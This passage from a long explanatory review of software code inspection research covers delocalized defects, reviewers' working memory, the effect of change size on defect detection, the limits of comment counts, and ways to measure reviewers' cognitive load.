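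The clearer difference is that systematic readers found far fewer local defects. In one of these defects, a method never used a parameter that it should have used. The checklist includes a question about unused parameters, and 83% of checklist readers found the defect, compared with 26% of systematic readers and 22% of use-case readers. Delocalized defects made up a larger share of what systematic readers found mainly because they found fewer local ones.

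The comparison probably favours the checklist, because 11 of the 14 defects resembled those Dunsmore had used to derive its questions. He acknowledges this, but adds that a company can base its checklist on its own past defects, so the result shows what a well-maintained checklist can do. A team that faces new kinds of defects can't count on the same advantage. Every group in the experiment also had guidance, so the experiment can't show how much the checklist improved on unguided reading.

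All three groups had trouble with missing code. None of the systematic readers found one delocalized defect, a missing method call, although 26% of checklist readers and 30% of use-case readers did. A specification derived from the code describes what the code does, so a reader can notice the omission only by comparing that specification with an independent account of what the code should do. The students had such accounts on a web page, but many apparently used them little. None of the 69 students found another delocalized defect, a subtle misuse of a library class.

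Dunsmore recommends that teams combine at least two techniques, but his figures don't show that this would help. If two readers miss defects independently, the discovery rates imply that a checklist reader and a systematic reader would together find about 9.4 of the 14 defects, while two checklist readers would find about 9.8. The mixed pair would find very slightly more of the delocalized defects and fewer of the local ones. It might find more overall if the checklist had been less well suited to the defects, but nobody has tested that with this material.

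### Later experiments

Abdelnabi, Cantone and colleagues (2004) compared a checklist and systematic reading with their own technique, functionality-based reading. They used a framework, a partly finished program that other programmers complete for their own purposes. Functionality-based reading gives readers a list of the framework's functions, with each function's location in the code and the other functions it uses, so readers don't have to discover the connections themselves.

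In Kaiserslautern, 28 pairs of students inspected about 1,000 lines of C++ containing 11 defects. Abdelnabi (2006) reports in *Building a Body of Knowledge from Families of Software Empirical Studies* that pairs using the checklist found 0.5 defects on average, pairs using systematic reading 0.75, and pairs using functionality-based reading 1.6. Functionality-based reading was significantly better than the other two, but the difference between systematic reading and the checklist was not significant. The students had learned Java, not C++, and the lecture on systematic reading was too short to explain it properly. Most pairs found one defect or none, so the experiment provides little evidence for or against Dunsmore's ranking.

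The researchers repeated the experiment in Rome with more advanced students and got much clearer results. Nine pairs using the checklist found ten defects in total, nine functionality-based pairs found 32, and eleven systematic pairs found 38. Functionality-based and systematic reading were both significantly better than the checklist, with no significant difference between them. This is the best result so far for systematic reading, and it reverses Dunsmore's ranking.

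However, Abdelnabi gave the systematic readers ready-made specifications, so they didn't have to do the work that had taken up so much of Dunsmore's students' time. They also had someone else's account of the code, which may expose a defect more easily than one they had derived from the faulty code themselves. The Rome result is therefore good evidence for giving reviewers a summary of each method, but weak evidence for making them write it. The checklist was also general, with little adaptation to frameworks.

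*The Significance of Participant Experience when Evaluating Software Inspection Techniques* (McMeekin, von Konsky and colleagues, 2009) reports the closest replication of the airline experiment. The study used Dunsmore's code and his 14 defects, but left out systematic reading and added usage-based reading, in which readers follow the use cases in order of their importance to users. The participants were 36 students in Australia and 27 professionals, 18 of whom had worked with Java for more than four years.

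The students found far fewer defects than Dunsmore's students did. They found an average of 3.4 defects with usage-based reading, 3.2 with the checklist and 1.7 with ordinary use cases. Of the eight delocalized defects, they found an average of 2.2, 1.5 and 1.0 respectively. The techniques did not differ significantly among either the students or the professionals, but the students' results differed significantly from the professionals'.

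Preparation may explain why the Australian students did so much worse than Dunsmore's on the same code. Dunsmore's students had written a whole airline booking system, practised their technique and worked for course credit. The Australian students were volunteers who were seeing the system for the first time and had heard at most one lecture on inspection. McMeekin and colleagues had expected lower results for this reason. On these figures, preparation may have made more difference than the choice of technique.

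It is unclear which of these groups best resembles reviewers at work. Dunsmore's students knew the system but had never inspected code before, and about half of them blamed their inexperience for the defects they missed. Professional reviewers would probably recognise library methods such as `after` and have less to look up. They might also be less willing to write a specification for every method, particularly if systematic reading does hold back skilled readers. None of these experiments tested whether professionals find more delocalized defects with systematic reading than without it.

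Participants also read code differently from reviewers today. They inspected complete new classes rather than edits to existing code. In Dunsmore's experiments they read on paper, and the rest of the system was on web pages without links from calls to their definitions. Checking a suspicion took more effort than it does in a modern programming tool, so reviewers today may leave suspicions unchecked less often than the experiments suggest.

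### How far apart do the pieces have to be?

Dunsmore defined delocalized defects differently across his experiments. In the library experiment, he marked a defect as delocalized if fully understanding it required information from outside the inspected lines. Under that rule, the swapped arguments in jEdit would not count, because the reviewer sees both the call and the definition. In the airline experiment, he counted defects whose evidence was spread over several classes, whether or not the reader could see them all, so the swap would count.

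Neither rule covers every case in which a reader has to connect distant lines. One of the library defects was a call to `purge` that came several lines too early. To notice it, students had to know what `purge` does, and that method came later in the code. Only 33% found the defect, and five of the six who did found it much later than its position in the code would suggest. But `purge` and the method that called it were in the same class and within the inspected lines, so Dunsmore treated the defect as local. Counting it as delocalized would widen the gap in that experiment, to 49% for delocalized defects and 80% for local ones.

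Dunsmore recorded whether the information needed to identify a defect was in one method, one class or several classes. In the airline experiment, averaged over the three techniques, students found the two single-method defects 68% of the time, compared with 41% for the four that involved a whole class and 43% for the eight that involved several classes. The rate fell when readers had to look beyond one method, but it fell no further when they had to look beyond one class. Two single-method defects are too few to establish this pattern, and the checklist asked directly about one of them.

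Distance can also mean several things, since two relevant lines may be in different classes but next to each other on the page, or in the same class but 300 lines apart. A reader may need one distant fact or four. Some distant facts are easy to guess, and the code or its documentation sometimes contains a hint of the defect. The conference room code called `daysBetween` where it should have called `halfDaysBetween`, a method in another class. This was a delocalized defect, yet 79% of unguided readers found it. Dunsmore suggests that the specification or the class diagram revealed it, or that students noticed that nothing used `halfDaysBetween`.

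How delocalized a defect is also depends on what the reader already knows. Someone who has used Java's date methods for years can see the mistake in `purge` by reading one line, so the defect is effectively local for them, while a student has to look up three other classes. A yes-or-no label assigned in advance can't reflect this difference between readers.

The label also can't separate the effect of distance from everything else that makes a defect hard, because in all these experiments the delocalized defects were different mistakes from the local ones. They more often involved library classes, for example, and some were omissions. To measure the effect of distance, researchers would have to plant the same mistake several times, with the same hints and the same number of facts to combine, and vary only how much other code separates those facts.

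## Do reviewers with more working memory find more defects?

Dunsmore believed that following every reference in a program would be too much for a reader's short-term memory, but he did not measure anyone's memory. Baum and colleagues measured participants' working memory in the experiment that began with the jEdit column change. If reviewers miss delocalized defects because they lose track of distant facts, people with more working memory should find more of these defects, and have a smaller advantage or none with local defects.

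### Fifty reviewers and three changes

The experiment ran in a web browser for six weeks in 2017. Baum and colleagues invited developers through personal contacts, mailing lists, social media and advertisements. They raffled three €200 prizes among participants whose efficiency was above the median. They also persuaded one company's whole development team of 16 to take part, one at a time, in a quiet room. Of the 92 people who submitted the first review, 50 finished all three. Of those 50, 46 were professionals, 40 had at least three years of experience, and 32 reviewed code at least once a week. None had contributed to jEdit.

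Everyone started with the column change and then reviewed two larger changes in random order.

| Change | Purpose | Files | Parts | Lines shown | Defects | Delocalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Let users rearrange columns | 2 | 3 | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| Large A | Move file tasks to a new system for background work | 7 | 15 | 490 | 9 | 2 |
| Large B | Let users combine whole-word search with search patterns | 7 | 21 | 233 | 10 | 3 |

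The researchers planted most of the 22 defects. Some were simple, such as a misspelled message, and others were hard, such as a variable that a complex algorithm no longer adjusted. Two of the researchers independently decided which defects were delocalized and then compared their answers. Participants had no time limit. They could not open the rest of jEdit, but every defect could be noticed without it.

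The three reviews took about an hour on average. Participants found a mean of 8.4 of the 22 defects, including 2.1 of the six delocalized ones. (Different orders of the parts in the large changes were another subject of the experiment.)

### The operation span test

After the reviews, 45 of the 50 participants took an optional working memory test called operation span. It is a complex span test, in which people remember items while solving small problems. The participant solves an arithmetic problem such as (2 × 3 + 12) / 2, briefly sees a letter such as J, and repeats these steps with new problems and letters. After three to seven letters, they have to reproduce the sequence. The test has two rounds of each length, or 2 × (3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7) = 50 letters, and each correctly remembered letter earns one point. A score of 42 is therefore a total across ten rounds, not the number of letters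 someone can hold in memory at once.

In Miller's experiments, people could silently rehearse a list until they repeated it. The sums in a span test interrupt rehearsal, so the score depends on how well a person remembers items while thinking about something else. A reviewer does much the same when remembering the inputs of one method while checking the logic of another. Earlier research had found that people with higher scores understand written text better, which is one reason Baum and colleagues expected a connection with code review.

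The participants' scores ranged from 17 to 50, with a mean of 41.9 and a median of 45.

### How strong is the connection?

Baum and colleagues measured the connection with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of people. A pair agrees if the person with the higher span score also found more defects, and disagrees if that person found fewer. Suppose three reviewers have scores of 35, 42 and 47 and find one, three and two defects. Two of the three pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. Tau ranges from −1, when all pairs disagree, to 1, when all agree.

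Many participants found the same number of defects, so Baum and colleagues used a version that corrects for ties:

```
tau-b = (C − D) / √((N − S) × (N − F))
```

C and D are the numbers of agreeing and disagreeing pairs, and N is the total number of pairs, 990 for 45 people. S is the number of pairs with equal span scores, and F is the number of pairs in which both people found the same number of defects.

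Tau was 0.24 for delocalized defects, 0.05 for all defects together and −0.01 for local defects. A tau of 0.24 means that when two participants differed in both their span scores and the number of delocalized defects they found, the one with the higher score had found more defects in roughly 62% of cases, or somewhat more, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

If working memory had no connection with how many delocalized defects reviewers find, about 1.9% of such experiments would still produce a tau of 0.24 or more by chance (p = 0.0186). For all defects, the corresponding figure is 31% (p = 0.3143). Running two tests makes a false positive more likely, so Baum and colleagues applied the Bonferroni–Holm correction. It requires the smaller p-value to be below 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 and, if it is, the other to be below 0.05. The result for delocalized defects is therefore statistically significant,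 but the result for all defects is not.

The result was only narrowly significant. Baum and colleagues tested only for a positive connection, which is reasonable because they had predicted one and it is hard to see how more memory could do harm. Testing for a connection in either direction would have roughly doubled the p-value to 0.037, above the limit. The contrast between delocalized and local defects is also less certain than it looks, because with 45 people each tau has a margin of error of about 0.2 in either direction, and neither test compared the two taus.

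Several other characteristics went with finding more defects:

| Characteristic | Tau with delocalized defects | Tau with local defects |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| How often the person reviews code | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Taking part at the company | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Span score | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Professional development experience | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Height of the screen | 0.22 | 0.20 |
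| Java experience | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Working memory was no more strongly correlated with finding delocalized defects than general experience was, and hardly more than screen height was. A taller screen shows more of a change at once, but its correlation may also reflect the company's computers, since the people tested there tended to have taller screens. Unlike experience and screen height, the working memory span score was correlated with finding delocalized defects but not at all with finding local ones.

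### Ten points or forty minutes

A regression estimates how much each factor contributes when the others stay the same. Baum and colleagues had a program choose the factors in steps, keeping one only if it improved the prediction enough to justify a more complicated formula. For the number of delocalized defects found, it kept four:

```
defects = −3.69 + 0.0215 × minutes + 0.0865 × span
          + 0.272 × practice + 0.848 × company
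```

The first factor is the time spent on the reviews, and the second is the span score. Practice is a questionnaire rating of how often the person reviews code. Company is 1 for people tested at the company and 0 for those who took part online.

If two online participants review code equally often and each spend 60 minutes on the three changes, but one has a span score of 35 and the other 45, the formula predicts that the second will find 0.0865 × 10 = 0.865 more of the six delocalized defects. Each additional minute adds 0.0215 to the predicted number of defects found, so the first would need about 40 minutes (0.865 / 0.0215) on top of the original 60 to catch up.

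Reviewers who spent more time also found more defects of other kinds. Time is the only factor left in the formula for all 22 defects, where 40 more minutes are associated with finding about 2.7 more defects. Ten more points of working memory span are associated with finding less than one more defect, and only among the delocalized defects.

The four factors together account for 54% of the variation in delocalized defects found, which is high for a study of human performance and probably an overestimate. When a program selects the best few of about a dozen factors using data from only 45 people, it tends to select factors that look stronger than they are by chance. The real contribution of a ten-point difference in span may well be smaller than estimated. Ten points is also a large difference, since the standard deviation was seven.

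People at the company tended to have lower span scores than those online, yet they found more delocalized defects. Comparing everyone together therefore understates the connection with memory. The regression corrects for this by treating the company as a separate factor.

### Necessary but not sufficient?

Baum and colleagues also plotted each person's span score against the number of delocalized defects they found. People with low scores found few, while results varied widely among people with high scores, some of whom also found few. The researchers infer that high capacity may be necessary for finding many delocalized defects but is not sufficient. A reviewer with an excellent memory can still miss these defects by skimming the change or never comparing a call with its definition.

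It is hard to establish that high working memory is necessary for finding most of the delocalized defects, because half of the participants scored 45 or more and only a handful scored far below the mean. If few people at any level of memory find most of these defects, a small group of low scorers might include nobody who did, just by chance.

Leaving out the person with the lowest score would weaken the result, but when Baum and colleagues calculated how much each person influenced it, someone else had more influence. They examined the three most influential people in each direction and kept them all. The one they considered most reasonable to exclude had spent little time on the reviews, and excluding that person would have strengthened the result.

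These correlations don't show that more working memory causes a reviewer to find more defects. People who do well on span tests also tend to do well on tests of general intelligence, so they may find more defects for reasons other than memory. The figure for local defects counts against the simplest version of this explanation, because a more intelligent or more motivated reviewer should find more local defects too. High scorers didn't simply read for longer, since the tau between span score and time was only 0.07. However, finding delocalized defects may take more reasoning as well as more memory, and the experiment can't separate the two.

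The most direct proof would be to change people's working memory capacity and see whether they find more defects, but Baum and colleagues rule this out on ethical grounds. Their one indirect check was whether people with low span scores lost more of their effectiveness than others when they moved from the small change to a large one, as would be expected if large changes overload memory. The difference was far from significant.

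### Weak points of the experiment

The main result depends on only six defects. Three of them, one in the column change and both delocalized defects in change A, were calls with two swapped arguments. The experiment may therefore have measured memory for the order of two similar values more than the ability to combine distant facts in general. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of defects could give different results, and that their yes-or-no label doesn't capture how far apart the relevant parts are.

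Nearly half of those who started did not finish. Most of them gave up during one of the large reviews, and on average they had less practice and had done worse on the small change. They never reached the span test, so nobody knows whether they also had less working memory. Baum and colleagues expect a more typical group of developers to show a stronger connection between working memory and defects found, because their participants were unusually good and motivated reviewers. This is plausible if mainly people with low working memory dropped out, but it remains a guess.

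The scores were also bunched near the top of the scale. Participants averaged nearly four points more than Baum and colleagues had expected from an earlier study of the test, and half of them were within five points of the maximum. The test could hardly distinguish good memories from excellent ones, which makes any connection harder to detect. The researchers favor the explanation that capable people volunteered, but they can't rule out a fault in their version of the test. Some participants may also have written the letters down, since 33 of the 45 took the test online, where nobody could see them. That would also explain why scores were lower at the company.

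People took the test after more than an hour of difficult work, so a low score may partly reflect tiredness. Those who felt fresher at the start tended to score higher (τ = 0.23). But freshness had little correlation with the number of delocalized defects they found, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the main result.

It is harder to judge how far the result applies to ordinary work. No program is equally familiar to dozens of professionals, so Baum and colleagues chose jEdit, which hardly any of the participants would know. A reviewer who works on a program every day has less to hold in mind, so differences in working memory may matter less. The changes also contained many more defects than usual, and one participant remarked that they rarely saw code that bad.

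### Has anyone repeated it?

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2018) published their software, raw data and analysis scripts online, so other researchers could repeat the experiment. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the memory result.

Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) came closest to a replication in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* They gave the same three changes, with the same defects, to developers at a company in India and analysed the results of 67. But they were testing checklists, and they asked participants in a questionnaire how demanding each review had been instead of testing their working memory. Most participants did not normally review code and found few defects, so they would not have been ideal for a replication anyway.

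*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) and *First Come First Served* (2022), a study of file position, both cite this finding as background, and both citations refer to the same experiment with 45 people. Rahman and colleagues go further, writing that the demands of review often exceed working memory capacity. The 2019 experiment can't support that claim, because it compared people with one another and did not measure whether anyone had reached their limit.

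### Memory, knowledge and programming

*Programming Skill, Knowledge and Working Memory Among Professional Software Developers* (Bergersen and Gustafsson, 2011) reports an indirect connection between working memory and general programming skill. According to *What makes a great programmer?* (2011), a summary of the study, 65 professionals spent two days on twelve Java tasks and answered a long questionnaire about the language. Some also took complex span tests. Knowledge of Java strongly predicted programming skill, with a coefficient of 0.77 on a scale where 1 would be perfect prediction. Once Bergersen and Gustafsson took knowledge into account, neither working memory nor longer experience made any further difference to skill.

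In their model, working memory affects programming skill through knowledge. People with more working memory understand difficult concepts more easily, so they learn more, and that knowledge makes them better programmers. Two people with equal knowledge should then perform equally well, whatever their memory scores. The evidence is limited because logistical problems left more than half of the participants without memory scores. At most 32 people had them, too few to rule out a modest direct effect of memory.

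The two results can both be true. A programming task calls mostly for things a person could have learned beforehand, such as how Java's lists behave. But a reviewer could not have known the argument order of a new jEdit method beforehand, and had to learn it during the review and remember it. Baum and colleagues' figures fit this reading. Participants with higher span scores tended to have more Java experience (tau = 0.22), but Java experience was almost unrelated to finding delocalized defects. However, years of experience are only a rough measure of knowledge, and Baum and colleagues did not test how much their participants knew.

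Working memory seems to matter even less in *Do Attention and Memory Explain the Performance of Software Developers?* by Piantadosi, Scalabrino and colleagues (2023). In this experiment, 32 participants, 29 of them students, wrote two short Java programs and repaired two others, with 30 minutes for each. Working memory had a correlation of 0.009 with the correctness of their solutions and −0.032 with the time they took. Programming experience was the only factor that helped to explain either correctness or time, and it accounted for just 3% of the variation in correctness.

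This experiment tested something different from Baum and colleagues' idea. Each task was a self-contained puzzle that required no knowledge of other code, so participants had few distant facts to connect. The memory test also differed from theirs. Participants had two minutes to translate as many symbols as they could into digits, using a key to nine symbols that stayed in view, so someone could do well by looking things up quickly without remembering much. The tasks were also very hard for this group, who on average got about a quarter of the way to a fully correct solution. A study like this could easily miss an effect that appears only when a person has to hold several facts in mind.

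Piantadosi and colleagues also describe a 2018 experiment by Oliveira and colleagues that is closer to code review. In it, 109 developers read code and looked for places where a programmer had used a library function insecurely. Their performance was unrelated to their scores on tests of memory and other mental abilities, and a later replication obtained similar results. This would make sense if the difficulty lies in knowing that a function is dangerous, since more working memory would not help a reader who has never learned this.

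Among beginners, the link between working memory and programming skill depends on how researchers measure that skill. *Toward Finding and Supporting Struggling Students in a Programming Course* (2024) summarises a 2020 study by Prat and colleagues in which working memory and reasoning mattered for some measures and a talent for languages mattered for others. Skill with numbers made no difference to any of the measures.

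### Should teams choose reviewers by memory?

Baum and colleagues suggest that teams could assign reviewers with more working memory to changes with more potential for delocalized defects. A team could also consider working memory when choosing reviewers for its most critical code. The working memory test takes only about ten minutes.

Choosing reviewers by working memory would help only a little, however. If a team always picked the higher scorer of two reviewers, it would get the one who finds more delocalized defects only slightly more than 60% of the time, ignoring ties. This would not help it find more local defects. The team would also have to predict which changes contain delocalized defects, and could easily pass over a lower-scoring colleague who knows the code well. If Bergersen and Gustafsson are right about knowledge, that colleague may be the better choice.

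Privacy is a more serious objection. Baum and colleagues made the span test optional partly because working memory is a component of general intelligence, which makes the scores more sensitive than the rest of their data. Five of the 50 participants did not take it, even though the experiment was anonymous and online. An employee would find it harder to refuse an employer, and could reasonably worry that the score would later affect their pay or promotion. A programming test would at least be more relevant to the job. Bergersen, Sjøberg and Dybå (2014) developed one by having 65 professionals solve 19 Java tasks. It was intended for purposes such as recruitment and assigning people to projects, but it measures skill at writing programs rather than reviewing them, and the participants needed two days for the tasks.

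Time and practice were more strongly associated with finding delocalized defects than working memory was, and a team can change both. The experiment doesn't prove that either would help, since participants chose how long to read and the most careful reviewers may have read for longer. But a team can find out whether more time helps by allowing more of it for changes that involve several files, without testing anyone's memory. Baum and colleagues conclude that reviewing well is mostly learned and that people with average abilities can do valuable work, which they take as support for mixed teams of reviewers.

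## Is the same defect harder to find in a larger change?

A team can also ask for smaller changes, and the experiment with the three jEdit changes tested whether this would help. In the small change, participants found 59% of the defects on average, at a rate of 15.7 defects per hour. In the two large changes, they found 35%, at 9.5 per hour. But the changes contained different defects, and Baum and colleagues warn that these averages depend heavily on which defects they planted. Two of the three defects in the small change were contradictory range checks on a single line. Participants might have found a much higher percentage in a large change full of equally visible defects.

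### One mistake in two sizes of change

For a fairer comparison, the researchers chose one kind of mistake, a call with two arguments in the wrong order, which occurs once in the small change and twice in large change A. They used only one kind because few others would fit into 31 lines of code and the experiment was already long. They know from professional experience that programmers swap arguments, sometimes with severe consequences, but they have no figures on how often it happens.

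Participants found the swap in the small change in 38 of 50 reviews, or 76%. They found each of the swaps in change A in 32% to 40% of reviews. Half of the participants reviewed change A before change B and half after it, which gives four comparisons of 25 people each:

| Comparison | Found only the swap in the small change | Found only the swap in A | Found both | Found neither | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
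| Swap 1, A before B | 10 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 0.001 |
| Swap 2, A before B | 11 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0.0005 |
| Swap 1, A after B | 10 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 0.0059 |
| Swap 2, A after B | 12 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 0.0017 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which counts only the people who found one swap and missed the other, because those who found both or neither don't show which is harder. If the two swaps were equally hard, which one each of these people found would be like a coin toss. In the top row, all ten of these people found the swap in the small change. The probability of ten coins all landing heads is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001. For swap 1 with A after B, ten out of eleven people found only the swap in the small change. Of the 2,048 ways eleven coins can land, 12 have at least ten heads, so the probability is 12/2,048 = 0.0059. With four tests, the strictest limit under the Bonferroni–Holm correction is 0.05/4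 = 0.0125, and all four p-values are below it.

The same 25 people appear in two of the four rows, so the rows are not four independent confirmations. Still, chance alone is very unlikely to have produced the difference.

Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in skill, but not differences between the changes. In the small change, the names in the call (`getToIndex`, then `getFromIndex`) are a clue that the order is wrong. If the calls in change A gave less of a clue, their swaps would be harder to find in a change of any size. Unlike the small change, change A also contains a lot of moved code. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to put the same faulty call into the same code and vary only how many other edits surround it. Baum and colleagues suggest building artificial changes for this purpose, though these would be somewhat less realistic.

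### Less time for each line

Participants spent an average of 8.5 minutes on the small change, 23.9 on change A and 26.9 on change B. That is about 16 seconds per line for the small change, 3 for change A and 7 for change B. At the pace of the small review, change A would have taken two and a quarter hours. Participants who spent longer on the reviews tended to find more defects, so haste is an obvious possible cause of missed defects.

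Seconds per line exaggerate the difference, however. Reviewers can reasonably skim moved code. *DeputyDev* (2025), a report on an AI review assistant, also notes that every review takes a fixed amount of time for things like switching from other work, which raises the time per line most in small changes. In the jEdit experiment, participants also had to get used to an unfamiliar program and review tool during the small review. They spent 2.8 minutes per change part in the small change, 1.6 in change A and 1.3 in change B. The large changes still got less time per part, but the gap is much narrower than it is per line.

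Time per line also doesn't explain the results for the two large changes. Participants spent more than twice as long on each line of change B, but found 35% of the defects in both changes. The similarity surprised Baum and colleagues, who suggest that they may have happened to choose two changes of similar difficulty, or that effectiveness may stop falling once a change reaches a certain size.

### Fatigue, motivation and order

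The small review always came first, because it also served as a warm-up. Participants were therefore fresher for it than for the large reviews, though they also knew the program less well. Randomising the order of all three changes would have dealt with this problem, but the researchers accepted it because earlier studies had already found a size effect.

The two large reviews did come in random order, so they give some idea of how much fatigue mattered. Participants spent an average of 30 minutes on the first large change and 21 on the second, and the number of defects they found fell from 3.7 to 3.0. But they did not get worse at finding swaps. Participants who reviewed change A last found its two swaps in 40% and 32% of reviews, compared with 36% and 32% for those who reviewed it earlier. If tiredness had caused the fall from 76%, another half hour of work should have lowered the figure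 further, unless tiredness had its full effect within the first eight and a half minutes, which is hard to believe.

Reviewers may instead have seen how long the large changes were and decided to skim them. Baum and colleagues say they can't tell whether participants were overloaded despite trying hard or put in less effort than the task needed. Participants tested at the company, who perhaps felt more obligation, cut their time less between the two large reviews than online participants did. The figures also exclude dropouts, including anyone who spent under five minutes on a review without leaving a comment. The fall in effectiveness might have been steeper with them included.

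### Was memory overloaded?

People with low span scores did not lose significantly more effectiveness on the large changes than others did. This is weak evidence against the memory explanation.

Only 45 people had span scores, too few to rule out a sizeable difference between low and high scorers. Between 40% and 46% of participants found the swap in the small change but missed a given swap in change A. If we split the 45 people into a lower and an upper half by span score, a rough calculation shows that this percentage would have to differ by nearly 30 points between the halves to be significant in an ordinary two-sided test. A difference of 50% against 35% would matter to a team choosing reviewers, but it would most likely not have been significant in this experiment.

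Memory could also be the cause even without a difference between the halves. A change with 15 parts may contain far more than anyone can remember, in which case a slightly better memory would hardly help. And a low scorer who already missed the swap in the small change could not do worse in the large one. A better test would use changes of several sizes, from one that everybody can remember to one that nobody can, to find the size at which low scorers start to fall behind. Measuring load directly during the review would also help.

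Results from AI reviewers suggest that a size effect does not require tiredness or boredom. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI review agents on changes with known bugs and found that they detected fewer bugs in larger diffs. They also did worse when a change mixed several kinds of edits, such as edits to source code, tests and configuration files. The size of the whole program made no significant difference after controlling for diff size. Some of the difficulty may lie in the number of places to check and connections to consider, but people and AI systems could miss bugs in large changes for different reasons.

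### Dividing one change into two

The usual advice is to split large changes. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, Di Biase and colleagues (2018) tested this on a small change with 28 developers and students. Participants first added three features to a small Java game to get to know its code. They then reviewed a change of about 100 lines across seven files that did two unrelated things: it gave one of the enemies a new strategy and moved a method shared by all enemies to a common parent class. Half saw the change as one pull request, and the others saw it as two, one for each purpose.

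Splitting the change into two pull requests did not help reviewers find more of the three planted defects. The 14 people with one pull request found 20 defects out of a possible 42, and the 14 with two found 17, a difference well within the range of chance. Both groups took 13 to 14 minutes on average. The only significant difference was in false positives: the group with one pull request reported six, and the group with two reported one (p = 0.03). The researchers did not correct for running several tests, and this difference would not have remained significant if they had.

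This is consistent with the jEdit result. Everybody had the same amount of code to read, usually in one sitting, and even the undivided change was short. The experiment tested whether separating two topics helps, not whether reading less does. In an earlier user study by Tao and Kim, however, which di Biase and colleagues summarise, students did better on review tasks with separated changes and took about the same time.

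### Defects found in real projects

Outside experiments, nobody knows how many defects a change contained, so researchers use other measures. The simplest is the number of defects found, but this can rise even when each defect is harder to find. Baum and colleagues describe a 2014 study of open-source projects in which reviewers found more defects in larger changes. They attribute this to larger changes having more defects to find, even though reviewers find a smaller share of them.

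Dividing the number of defects found by the number of lines does not solve the problem, because the result still depends on how many defects the code contains. The blog post *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* repeats well-known advice from a study by Smart Bear and Cisco to keep changes below 200 lines, because reviewers found far more defects per line in small changes. In the jEdit changes, participants' effectiveness was the same for both, yet they found about 15 defects per thousand lines in change B and 6 in change A, because change B had more defects per line.

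*Modern Code Review*, an online guide, cites a 2025 study of 212,687 pull requests by Mariotto and colleagues to support a limit of 200 to 400 lines. According to the guide, between 66% and 75% of all detected defects were in changes of that size. This share doesn't show what fraction of the defects in those changes reviewers found. Suppose small changes contain 100 defects and reviewers find 80, while medium-sized changes contain 1,000 and reviewers find 400. Medium-sized changes then account for 83% of the defects found, even though reviewers found only 40% of the defects in them, compared with 80% in small changes.

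Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked instead for defects that reviewers had missed. They collected 330,343 pull requests with at least two files from 182 GitHub projects, and counted a file as having had a hidden bug if the next change to it was part of a bug fix. By this measure, more than 60% of files had a hidden bug in pull requests with two or three files, 35% in those with ten, and more than 59% in those with 20 or more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones spread their attention too thinly.

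This is weak evidence that ten files is a good size. The researchers identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" or "error" in the developers' descriptions, and a fix may concern a much older bug or a new requirement. The percentages cover only files that somebody changed again, and they depend on how many bugs developers introduced as well as how many reviewers missed. A two-file change may often be a quick repair to troublesome code that soon needs another repair, and the analysis did not control for how complex a file was or how often people edited it. The overall association was also weak, at 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

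### What comment counts leave out

Many studies use review comments as a sign of attention. In the data from Rahman and colleagues, each additional file in a change lowered the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%. If a file in a two-file change has a 30% chance of a comment, this implies a chance of about 15% in a twelve-file change. Reviewers would still comment on more files in total, about 1.8 on average instead of 0.6. Larger changes therefore seem to get more attention if we count comments per change, but less if we count them per file.

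Neither count measures effectiveness. A file without comments may be correct, or the reviewer may have skipped it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study at Microsoft in which only 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that automated comments can inflate the totals further. In the Java game experiment, the group with two pull requests made more comments than the other group (37 against 33) but found fewer defects. In the GitHub data, files that later needed a bug fix had been slightly more likely to receive comments than other files, probably because reviewers comment more on difficult code.

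Another problem with comments per line is that the rate falls when people write more code, even if they receive just as many comments. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied open-source AI projects, where the typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for pull requests with traces of AI use and to 46% for the rest. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests reduced attention. But if a contributor submitted 183% more code and received the same number of comments, the rate would fall to 35% of its earlier level. The two sets of figures don't cover exactly the same pull requests, so the comparison is rough, but much of the decline could have happened without reviewers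 writing fewer comments.

The content of comments can reveal more than their number. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) examined 92,042 comments on pull requests by coding agents, which are AI systems that write code with little step-by-step human direction. In 6.5% of the comments, the reviewer named something that already existed in the program outside the change. Such comments were more common in larger programs. They show that a reviewer connected the change with distant code, but not whether the connection exposed a defect. The true share is probably higher than 6.5% because Farrag's method misses many references.

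## How can a reviewer's cognitive load be measured?

Comments show what a reviewer noticed, but not how hard they had to think. If reviewers miss delocalized defects because they have too much to remember, their cognitive load should rise when they have to keep one part of a change in mind while reading another. Span tests can't show whether it does, because they measure capacity rather than load. Nobody can observe load directly, so researchers infer it from something it probably affects, such as a rating, a reaction time or pupil size, although other things affect all of these too.

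### Asking the reviewer

The simplest method is a questionnaire. One of the most common is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in which people rate a task on six scales, including mental demand, effort, time pressure and frustration.

Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues used a different questionnaire in their 2022 experiment with the three jEdit changes. After each review, participants rated six statements about mental load and six about mental effort from 1 to 7, and the ratings were averaged. The researchers chose this method because it works online, needs no equipment and does not disturb the review. Participants with more Java experience reported lower load (correlation of −0.32), as did those with more code review experience (−0.38), which we would expect if the ratings measure load correctly.

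However, a combined score doesn't distinguish a reviewer who finds a change difficult from one who finds it manageable but tries hard. In this experiment, people with higher scores found more defects in the small change. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that these participants had to make an effort to find any. A rating given at the end also covers the whole review and relies on the reviewer's memory, so it can't show whether load rose at a particular line.

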